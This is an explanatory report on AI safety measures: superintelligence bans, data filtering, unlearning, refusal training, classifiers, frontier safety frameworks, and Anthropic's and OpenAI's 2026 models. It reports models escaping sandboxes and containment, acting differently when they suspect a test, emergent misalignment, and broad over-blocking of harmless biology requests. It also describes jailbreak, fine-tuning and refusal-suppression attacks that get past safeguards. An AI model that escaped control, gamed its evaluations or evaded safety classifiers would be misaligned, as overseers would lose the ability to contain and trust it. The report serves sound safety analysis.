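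This supports broad measures only up to a point, because isolation is itself a broad measure, and OpenAI's models broke out of an environment that was supposed to contain them. The company took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Wildavsky's idea of learning from error fits Anthropic's response better, since one company's disclosure led another to find problems it had overlooked.

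Monitoring may also become harder. Mondaq describes research by the UK's AI Security Institute on models that cheat by going beyond their task or breaking its rules. It suggests that as models become more capable, their cheating could become harder to detect and do more damage.

### Pauses and bans

A ban on building a model is the broadest safety measure, because a model that doesn't exist can't cause harm of any kind. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Individuals who broke the law could face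 up to 20 years in prison, and the government could dissolve companies that did so.

The pause depends least on identifying a risk. In *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, Landes (2026) writes that it would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Regulators would not have to find anything dangerous in a particular model. The pause would also do more than delaying the biology model's release, because it would stop development inside the company as well as public use.

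The ban itself responds to identified risks, above all loss of control, although it would also prevent many other harms. Its scope depends on how the bill defines superintelligence, and the sponsors narrowed their definition in September. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of domains or tasks. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh report that some models already match or exceed people on particular types of task, so a court might have applied that definition to existing models. The definition in the release that accompanied the bill, reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed human abilities in most domains. Under both definitions, a system also qualifies if it is capable enough to disempower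 humanity.

#### Precursor traits

The bill also bans systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such traits, and any one is enough for a ban, according to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason. The traits include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with such a trait, even for use inside a company.

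Reason objects that this would make existing AI illegal, citing the sponsors' own press release, which stated that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. Reason also cites a November estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. It is debatable whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but Reason notes that "automate" has no such qualifier.

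This is a convincing reading of the text, but the sponsors might not see it as a criticism. Casar said the bill would immediately halt some dangerous capabilities, including AI's ability to develop new AI. The new department would supervise the removal of such capabilities, so a company might be able to keep a modified version of its model, though methods for removing capabilities have a poor record.

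Reason's other complaint is weaker. Reason objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done, but governments restrict explosives on the same basis. The penalties, however, cover reckless as well as intentional violations, which is harsh if developers can't easily tell whether a model has a banned trait until they have trained and tested it.

#### The case for stopping

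The sponsors rely heavily on the summer's incidents and on the companies' own promises. Meta and OpenAI had said they would stop development if they could no longer make their technology safe, and Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. Sanders and Casar argue that the companies have done nothing meaningful to back up these promises, and present the bill as a way to enforce them. But the bill goes further than the promises, because the pause would apply until the government had its rules in place, whether or not a company had met its own conditions for stopping.

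Some people in the industry, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, support the bill. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, argues that governments should act without waiting for another warning shot. This makes most sense if the next mistake could be irreversible. If people could recover from it, Wildavsky's preference for learning from errors would be a reason to continue carefully.

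A pause also reduces harm only if something improves while it lasts. Companies that resumed a year later with the same models and safeguards would mostly have postponed the harm. But if they used the year for research that made later systems 20% less dangerous, the pause would have a lasting effect of *b* = 0.2. Todd is unsure how valuable a complete and indefinite pause would be, but thinks one extra year could reduce the risks significantly if it came just as AI was becoming able to speed up its own development.

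The effect of a pause also depends on who takes part. If half of the expected harm comes from developers in countries that ignore the pause, a US law can remove at most half of the harm. Raus (2026) predicts in *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* that China would not comply and that the United States would lose AI tools it needs for cyberdefence. Sanders and Casar want the government to pursue international agreements and use export controls, but the domestic pause would not depend on the success of those measures.

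Raus would rather enforce existing laws against fraud, hacking and theft, and fill any gaps with narrow rules. This approach deals with harms that legislators already recognise but offers little protection against new kinds of harm, or against a disaster so large that punishing someone afterwards would achieve nothing. However, Sunstein points out that inaction does harm too, since a long pause would delay medical research and other benefits of advanced AI.

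"Precursors" has a different meaning in a British bill that the campaign group ControlAI drafted and Alex Sobel MP introduced in September 2026. According to Mondaq, the bill's precursors are resources or inputs that developers could use to build superintelligence. The authorities would monitor and restrict them so that they could not materially contribute to such a system. Regulators may find it easier to track inputs than to test every model for a list of traits, but many of these inputs are useful for harmless AI too.

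The American bills were still in committee after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, according to Landes. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar had already described this process as a target of the original bill. Reason found that the term appears only once in that bill, without a definition. A narrower law would have to define it and specify how much of the research an AI may do, since companies already use their models for part of it.

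## How precisely can a measure be aimed at one risk in an AI model?

A ban takes away everything a model could do, but developers usually want to remove only the abilities that would help with a particular harm. The developer of the biology model could try to do this by removing dangerous material from the training data, removing the knowledge after training, training the model to refuse, or screening its conversations with a separate filter. These methods act on documents, the model's internal workings, its learned behavior or individual conversations rather than on the risk itself, so their precision depends on how closely those things are tied to the harm.

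### Removing dangerous material from the training data

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the text of a huge number of documents. If a developer removes certain documents beforehand, the model can't learn directly from them.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights). These models are small by current standards, so the researchers could train several from scratch that differed only in their data. Their filter first flagged every document that contained two or more terms from a list associated with biological threats. A small classifier could then check the flagged documents and clear the harmless ones.

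For most of pretraining, the filtered models' data excluded every document flagged by the keyword list, 8.4% of the total. In the final phase, which used more specialised material, the researchers compared two filters. The wide filter removed every flagged document (9.4% of the total), while the narrow filter removed only those the classifier confirmed (5.0%). The classifier cleared nearly half of the flagged documents, which suggests that a keyword list catches a lot of harmless science.

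The researchers tested what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as harmless stand-ins for knowledge a weapon maker might need. Many of the questions are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the rest, the unfiltered model scored 43.2%, the model with the wide filter 34.7% and the model with the narrow filter 33.9%. The wide filter removed more science but gave no better protection on this test.

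The narrow filter did little harm to the model's other abilities. The filtered model scored 44.7% on a broad test of general knowledge, one percentage point below the unfiltered model, and did slightly better on three tests of comprehension and everyday reasoning. These averages could still hide a loss in specialised biology, where legitimate researchers would notice it most.

Filtering was also hard to undo. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text related to biological threats, more than ten times what earlier methods applied after pretraining withstood. O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a large number, because someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. Finding suitable text may be the greater obstacle. The WMDP test questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and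 they cover only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When a question came with a summary of a paper that contained the answer, the filtered models did well. Campos and colleagues warned about this gap in models that can read long inputs. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that hosts its own model could make use of the gap by connecting a filtered model to a library of sensitive knowledge, but only for users it trusts.

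The researchers also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the test questions. The researchers suspect the false documents still made the models more familiar with biology, which helped them guess.

### Why filtering works less well on tendencies

Some risks come from how a model tends to behave rather than from what it knows. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering training data helps with these risks. They compared two 1.7-billion-parameter models trained by another group, one on ordinary data and the other on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly better at resisting further training meant to make it comply with harmful requests, and it was considerably worse at resisting one kind of prompt-only attack.

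The researchers think this is because specialised knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training data. A model that has never read about a laboratory technique is unlikely to work out its details. Insulting someone takes no special knowledge, and a model can pick up the style from many ordinary documents. Other researchers have suggested that models need some familiarity with bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this may be true of tendencies but not of scientific facts.

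This is still a hypothesis, and the evidence on tendencies comes from very small models. If it is right, filtering suits some risks much better than others. Of the four risks that the EU code specifies in advance, biological weapons depend most clearly on specialised knowledge. Manipulation and loss of control depend more on tendencies, and a developer could hardly remove every document in which someone deceives someone else.

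### Removing knowledge after training

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to make a finished model forget, which is known as unlearning. In one method, circuit breaking, the developer prepares two collections of text, one to retain and one to forget. Further training preserves the model's internal activity on the first collection and scrambles it on the second. The developer can make the target as narrow as the second collection.

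In the experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, circuit breaking suppressed the biological knowledge about as well as filtering did and, like filtering, had little effect on general abilities. It did slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse when the models could not see the answer options. Unlike filtering, it also made the models worse at using dangerous information provided with the question.

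But circuit breaking quickly stopped working when the researchers trained their models further on ordinary Wikipedia text, while the filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not change. A company that trained a circuit-broken model on its own documents might therefore remove the protection by accident.

Other tests have had similar results. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, then tested them on other such facts. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on facts the retraining had not included, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that 16 steps of further training could undo the leading unlearning methods.

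The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) lists unlearning as an exploratory method and says that developers rely more on measures they apply once a model is in use. It adds that a model may work out unlearned knowledge from related information it still has.

How much this matters depends on who has access to the weights. Anyone who downloads or steals them can retrain the model, but customers of a hosted model normally can't, unless the company sells retraining as a service. Unlearning therefore gives a hosted model only weak protection against someone who steals its weights, so the developer still needs to secure them.

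### Training a model to refuse

Most developers also train their models to decline harmful requests. They show the model examples of good refusals, or reward answers that human raters or another model rank higher. This training targets a certain kind of request but leaves the dangerous knowledge in place, so it fails whenever the model doesn't recognise a request as harmful or somebody finds a way round the refusal. It reduces the model's usefulness mostly through over-refusal, which the benchmarks in an earlier section measure.

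Refusal training is no more durable than unlearning. For *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues retrained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's customisation service. Training on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and made the model comply with nearly any harmful instruction. Training on harmless data also weakened its refusals, but less. Companies have since added checks to such services, but these do not protect models whose weights anyone can download.

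Chat models do not appear to have separate mechanisms for refusing requests about weapons, fraud and malware. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 openly available chat models and found that refusals of very different requests depended on one shared pattern of internal activity. Strengthening the pattern made the models refuse harmless requests as well, while suppressing it made them stop refusing harmful ones.

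A developer can therefore write a narrow rule about pathogens and still change how readily the model refuses in general. A failure can be just as broad, because an attack that disables the shared pattern affects refusals on every subject. The models studied were mostly older, and a developer could train newer ones to reason about each rule separately. Still, good refusals in a test of one named risk don't show that the developer has changed only the response to that risk.

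### Classifiers that screen requests and answers

A classifier checks a model's inputs and outputs without changing the model itself. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic described one design in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The developer first writes a "constitution", a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. A language model then generates many examples of both, and the developer trains the classifiers on them. One classifier screens requests and another screens answers as the main model writes them. To respond to a new threat, the developer can rewrite the constitution and retrain the classifiers.

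In an automated test with 10,000 artificial attacks, the first system cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It refused 0.38% of real traffic and used 23% more computing power. Human testers had spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an earlier prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but that prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The human test results and the low refusal rate therefore come from different versions.

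*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports weaknesses in the 2025 approach. Some attacks spread a harmful request over a longer text, and others disguised the answer so that it looked harmless on its own. The attacks also made the model less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with another. A successful attack may therefore produce poor advice, though an attacker could look for one that weakens the model less.

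The researchers responded by having a single classifier check each answer together with the request. This made the system more robust but required about 50% more compute, so they looked for ways to reduce it. In the final design, a simple formula called a probe reads the model's internal activity during every conversation. The probe uses almost no extra compute, and it passes only the suspicious conversations, about 5.5% of the total, to a full classifier.

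Human testers tried to get answers to eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. The table counts "high-risk" failures, in which a single attack got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Design | High-risk failures | Attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
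| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The fall in cost is large, and no tester in the study's bounty programme found an attack on the last design that worked on all eight questions. There is weaker evidence that the last design is more robust than the first. At the first design's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 failures on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The test is even weaker evidence that the probe made the system more robust than the pair of classifiers in the third row. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for that third design, with considerable effort and automated tools.

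#### Who bears the cost of a low refusal rate?

Anthropic ran the final design on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of requests, including any it was right to flag. The biology filter in the earlier example wrongly blocked 1% of harmless requests, a rate 20 times as high.

A filter with a low overall refusal rate can still block a large share of the requests from a small group of users. Suppose again that a model receives 10 million requests a day, of which 50,000 concern sensitive biology. If a filter blocks 0.05% of all requests, and all 5,000 of those concern sensitive biology, it blocks one in ten of the sensitive biology requests. Cunningham and colleagues found signs of this, since the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did. To show how precise its filter is, a developer would have to report the refusal rate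 for biologists as well as the overall rate.

A classifier can also be no narrower than its constitution. The tests covered weapons of mass destruction, so a low refusal rate for that system does not show whether it reduces the risk of fraud or loss of control. Even within biology, the developer has to decide which requests to forbid. OpenAI's system, for example, first identifies requests that concern biology, then checks those more carefully.

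### Knowledge that serves both vaccines and weapons

Better classifiers make fewer mistakes, but some useful work requires the same knowledge as dangerous work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, gives two examples. Developing a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it is meant to stop, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from toxins in snake venom. Such knowledge is called "dual-use" because people can use it to do good or harm.

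Attackers can exploit the overlap by presenting a request as ordinary research. Suppose 1,000 vaccine researchers and one attacker ask a model the same question in the same words. A filter that checks only the text must block all 1,001 requests or let them all through, however accurate it is. To distinguish the attacker, the developer needs information about each person or what else they have asked.

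Computer security has the same problem. Someone who finds a flaw in a program can repair it or exploit it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, worked with Anthropic through 2026 to find and fix such flaws. One of its engineers told Help Net Security that the latest model roughly doubled its predecessor's results on measures of success (*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). A filter that stopped criminals from searching Firefox for flaws would also stop Mozilla, unless the AI developer could tell them apart.

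Narrow filtering of training data is also limited because dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless material. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that combines general chemistry with unrelated optimisation techniques and can then help with a harmful synthesis. Neither subject is dangerous alone, so a filter for dangerous documents would leave both in the data. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments may understate this problem because they used small models, and a more capable model can probably infer more from the remaining data.

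The developer can respond by removing a wider range of material, but each extension also removes more useful knowledge. According to the Frontier Model Forum, removing all dual-use content would severely reduce a model's value in science, medicine and security. The Forum also mentions the option of training specialised models. A hospital could have a model that is excellent at diagnosis but has little information about producing pathogens. The developer would then have to build and maintain many models, and it is unclear how well this would prevent users from restoring the missing abilities.

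### When narrow training changes a model broadly

Unlearning and refusal training both change a model's weights, and the effects can spread far beyond the intended target. The best-known demonstration is *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley, Tan and colleagues, who trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The examples contained nothing about politics, violence or the future of AI. Yet when the researchers asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as praising the idea of AI ruling over people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

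The researchers then changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was just as bad, but the broad change disappeared. The model had apparently learned something from the deception in the original examples, beyond how to write bad code. This makes it harder to predict how far a training measure's effects will spread from its subject alone, since both experiments used insecure code but only the original examples produced the broad change.

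Effects can also spread in a helpful direction. Researchers at OpenAI found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour in models that had become misaligned in this way (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). In earlier work on turning text predictors into assistants, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained models to follow instructions using examples that were almost entirely in English. The models also became better at following instructions in other languages and at answering questions about code.

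A developer might therefore train the biology model to decline requests about pathogens and find that it has become more careful about fraud, or that it now refuses to discuss food hygiene. Only testing can reveal such side effects, and the tests have to cover subjects outside the risk register.

Filtering and classifiers are less prone to this problem, though not immune. A classifier that screens conversations doesn't alter the model, so removing it restores the original behaviour. Removing documents from the training data does change what the model learns, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that losing so much text may affect behaviour in ways that standard tests don't detect.

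### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic combined these ideas in its 2026 releases, and found it hard to make a filter narrow. When the company released Claude Fable 5 in June, it also gave a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, called Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of organisations that protect computer systems and infrastructure.

Fable 5 had filters for biology, chemistry and cyberattacks, and another for distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. Distillation is partly a commercial concern, so not every filter was there to prevent a disaster. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that Anthropic had also planned to secretly degrade answers for people who seemed to be developing rival models. After researchers protested, Anthropic switched to telling users that a weaker model would answer.

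Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledged that the company had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model quickly, and that they would catch some harmless requests. The safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they covered almost everything in biology. When Understanding AI asked "What is protein?" the day after the launch, the weaker model answered.

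Anthropic blocked a wide range of questions at first because its tests had found that Fable 5 could give someone trying to make a biological weapon significant help that was not easily available elsewhere. The company judged that the possible harm justified the inconvenience to users. An older Claude model answered the blocked questions, so users lost less than they would have with a refusal.

A wide filter did not guarantee protection against attack. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 hours of testing before the launch had not produced a universal jailbreak. Soon afterwards, the US government imposed export controls because of a jailbreak technique. Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026) reports that the models returned at the start of July with a new classifier that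 blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic could build this precisely targeted measure only because someone had already found the technique.

#### Narrowing the filter

In August Anthropic cut the biology requests that went to the weaker model by about 85%, mainly by rewriting the classifier's constitution. Over several weeks, the company revised the line between allowed and forbidden content with outside experts' help, then retrained and retested the classifier. Fable 5 could now interpret laboratory results, discuss symptoms and help students with biology. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed off limits, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*, so the model still could not be used for some drug development.

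Anthropic expects some mistakes to remain because it deliberately keeps a safety margin. The classifier blocks some low-risk requests that are close to dangerous ones, and a smaller margin would make it easier for an attacker to get past it.

The next step came on 9 November with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer blocks in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, more than half of Fable 5.1's blocks added no protection. Outsiders can check the number of blocks more easily than the robustness, because users notice when a model stops answering, while attackers have no reason to report getting past the safeguards.

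Even after these changes, Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks and high-risk security work, such as testing a network by attacking it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes these blocks as strong safeguards that make it possible to offer the model to everyone. They still prevent legitimate researchers from using the model for much of their work, because a filter cannot reliably separate most biology research from the part that would help an attacker.

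#### Selecting users instead of requests

Anthropic handles the overlap by restricting who can use Mythos 5.2. As with the earlier pairs, Mythos and Fable differ only in their safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations apply for access through a separate verification programme for each field. A vaccine laboratory whose work Fable's safeguards would block can use Mythos if Anthropic approves it.

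A developer can also limit access by task. Business customers outside the cybersecurity programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks repairs, but they don't get general access to the less restricted model.

The dangerous abilities remain in both versions. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's commentary on Anthropic's safety report, describes an exercise in which expert teams used the model for work on viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 16 participants, 13 said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. The plans were still flawed, and none scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

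Neither the classifiers nor the vetting is aimed at what the model might do on its own initiative. Anthropic tested this by putting Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. The model could complete most of the tasks only by escaping. It used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But Help Net Security also reports that the new models voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use.

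## How do AI developers tie measures to risks, and where does the link break?

The filters on Claude Fable are part of a larger system. Most leading developers have a safety framework, a published policy on how they assess severe risks and what measures they will take. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that had published one by late 2025, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and xAI. In most frameworks, the developer picks a few severe risks, describes how capable a model would have to be to make each one much worse, and explains what the developer will do when a model reaches that level.

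### Which risks get a threshold?

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Developer | Risks with capability thresholds | What a threshold triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | The company's own plan, next to a more demanding recommendation for the whole industry |
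| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Safeguards before release at the "High" level, and during development at the "Critical" level |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated research and misalignment | A recommended level of security, and a process for developing other safeguards |

Fable has a filter for cyberattacks, but Anthropic's main policy has no threshold for them. The company limits that policy to the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. It covers cyberattacks in a separate compliance framework, published to meet California's SB 53, so someone who read only the main policy would not find the risk that the filter addresses.

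OpenAI chooses risks by much the same criteria as the Frontier Model Forum, but defines them more specifically. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and people must not have been able to cause the harm with the tools of 2021. OpenAI also requires a way to measure the ability that could lead to the harm. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework therefore applies only to specific, named and measurable threats.

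The requirement to measure the ability partly explains why OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to a list of "research categories" in 2025, since nobody can fully study them outside a classified setting. For most risks on that list, the company promises research and a few precautions rather than a full set of safeguards once a model reaches a threshold.

Regulation can lead a developer to cover a risk again after dropping it. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 because the harm did not fit its definition of severe. The EU code makes harmful manipulation one of its four fixed risks, so OpenAI includes it in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets the code and SB 53. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

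### How far do the frameworks go for biological weapons?

All three developers would have a threshold for the biology model. The table shows the lowest threshold at which each company's framework treats the risk as severe or catastrophic.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Catastrophic damage from known kinds of weapon | More frequent terrorist attacks with known kinds of weapon | Additional harm on a severe scale |
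| Attacker | Someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | A "novice" with basic relevant training | Someone with low to medium resources |
| Ability | Significant help with making or obtaining a weapon and using it | Meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021 | Help in "reference scenarios", compared with having no generative AI |
| Measures | Classifiers, vetted access, outside testing, security controls | Security controls and misuse safeguards that meet the "High" standard | "Security level 2+" and a set of safeguards for the company to develop |

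Each framework names the harm and describes the attacker, but none sets out the steps between them or explains which measure would interrupt which step. OpenAI comes closest in its tests, which cover five stages of making a biological weapon: having the idea, acquiring materials, producing more of the agent, preparing it for use and releasing it. But its framework has one list of possible safeguards against malicious users for all its risk categories, and does not assign safeguards to those stages.

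OpenAI links safeguards to risks in detail in an internal document, the Safeguards Report. Staff identify the plausible ways the harm could happen, match each to specific safeguards, and choose a test and a pass mark for every safeguard. This is close to the procedure in Guide 51. The company promises to publish information about the safeguards of any model above the High threshold, but may summarise or redact it. The public can therefore read the procedure for linking measures to risks but may not see the result.

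OpenAI explains less about how it ties measures to risks in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for regulators, than in the voluntary document. The framework describes three tiers for biological and other weapons, the upper two in almost the same words as the High and Critical thresholds, but its section on safety mitigations assigns no measure to any tier. OpenAI writes only that it tailors measures to a model's capability and deployment "as appropriate".

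Google DeepMind recommends enough security to protect the model's weights against insiders and well-resourced groups that don't work for a state, but no more than that. It reasons that a theft of the weights could do great damage because defences against some of these weapons are hard to build. But the people whom the model would help most have limited resources and probably couldn't carry out a sophisticated theft.

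Google DeepMind's framework assigns the same level of security to cyberattacks and manipulation, but for different reasons. State hackers might want a model that is good at cyberattacks, but defenders could use AI too, and stricter security would slow innovation. Manipulation causes harm more slowly, and society has other ways to resist it. Google DeepMind reasoned about each risk separately, yet a single set of security controls would satisfy all three entries.

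A scenario can also justify leaving a measure out. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that its security standard need not cover sophisticated insiders. In its biological weapon scenario, the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely through a universal jailbreak than through theft. The few employees who might be able to steal the weights hardly changed that risk. This is targeting in a strict sense, and it depends heavily on the scenario, because the same insiders would matter a great deal for a risk in which one thief is enough.

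### Why Anthropic stopped listing measures in advance

Early versions of Anthropic's policy defined "AI Safety Levels", each with a list of required controls. Anthropic still uses the levels to describe its current protections, but it found such lists too rigid for future models and now prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue. For the lower biological threshold, the developer should make a strong case that neither using the model nor stealing its weights will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

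Requiring a strong argument instead of listed controls lets a developer replace a weak measure without amending the policy. It also makes the policy harder for outsiders to enforce, because people can disagree more easily about whether an argument is strong than about whether a listed control exists. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good assessment and would like third parties to judge the arguments.

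A rewrite in February 2026 also loosened the link by separating what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The gap is clearest at the higher biological threshold, where a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new weapon. The industry recommendation probably calls for about the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to such threats.

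Anthropic explains the separation as a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. It does promise to delay a highly capable model if it is clearly ahead of its competitors and can't show that catastrophic risk is contained. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's measures also depend on other companies' conduct as well as on the risk. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another company releases a comparably dangerous model without them, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than that company. Google DeepMind considers what other public models can do when it judges how much risk its own model adds.

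### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached a risk threshold for which nobody had specified the measures. OpenAI's 2025 framework listed no safeguards for models at the Critical level and said the company would halt further development until it had specified them. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach this level for cyberattacks. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

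OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) names two paths to harm and describes safeguards and tests for each.

| Path to harm | Main safeguards | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| People use Astra for cyberattacks | Training to refuse, classifiers, stricter limits for suspicious accounts, restricted access to advanced abilities | Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
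| Astra takes harmful action without permission | Training to respect restrictions, monitors that read its reasoning and stop unauthorised actions | Astra never tried to break into the surrounding systems in tests that tempted it to, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% |

This link is much more complete than those in the biology entries. Someone who disagrees can say which path is missing or which safeguard seems weak. The second test also drew on the Hugging Face incident, so OpenAI was testing for a kind of failure that had already happened. But both results describe the model's own behaviour and don't show how often the monitors would catch a model that did misbehave.

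Outsiders can't tell from the available dates whether OpenAI stopped for as long as its framework required, because the dates don't show when Astra crossed the threshold or when OpenAI had specified the safeguards for it. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development for several weeks while it strengthened the protections. It paused certain training for two weeks after the incident, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and restarted a large training run on 28 August, once new requirements were in force. The announcement came four days later, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) dates the release to 3 September.

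### A capability is not a risk

Critics object that these thresholds measure a model's capabilities rather than the expected harm. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with international standards, including ISO 31000, Guide 51 and the standard for medical devices. It finds that the frameworks often don't explicitly state their definition of risk, the reasons for choosing a threshold, or how test results relate to the severity and likelihood of harm.

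Suppose 20 people a year seriously try to make a biological weapon. Without the biology model 1% of them succeed, and with its help 3% do. If all 20 can use the model, the expected number of attacks rises from 0.2 a year to 0.6. If vetting keeps out all but two of them, it rises only to 0.24. The model has the same ability and would cross the same threshold in both cases, but it adds ten times as much risk without vetting.

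Thresholds for different risks are also hard to compare. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for biology if it can help novices make known weapons, and for self-improvement if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The definitions don't show whether these two levels represent similar amounts of expected harm. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that developers tie each threshold to severity and likelihood to make such comparisons possible.

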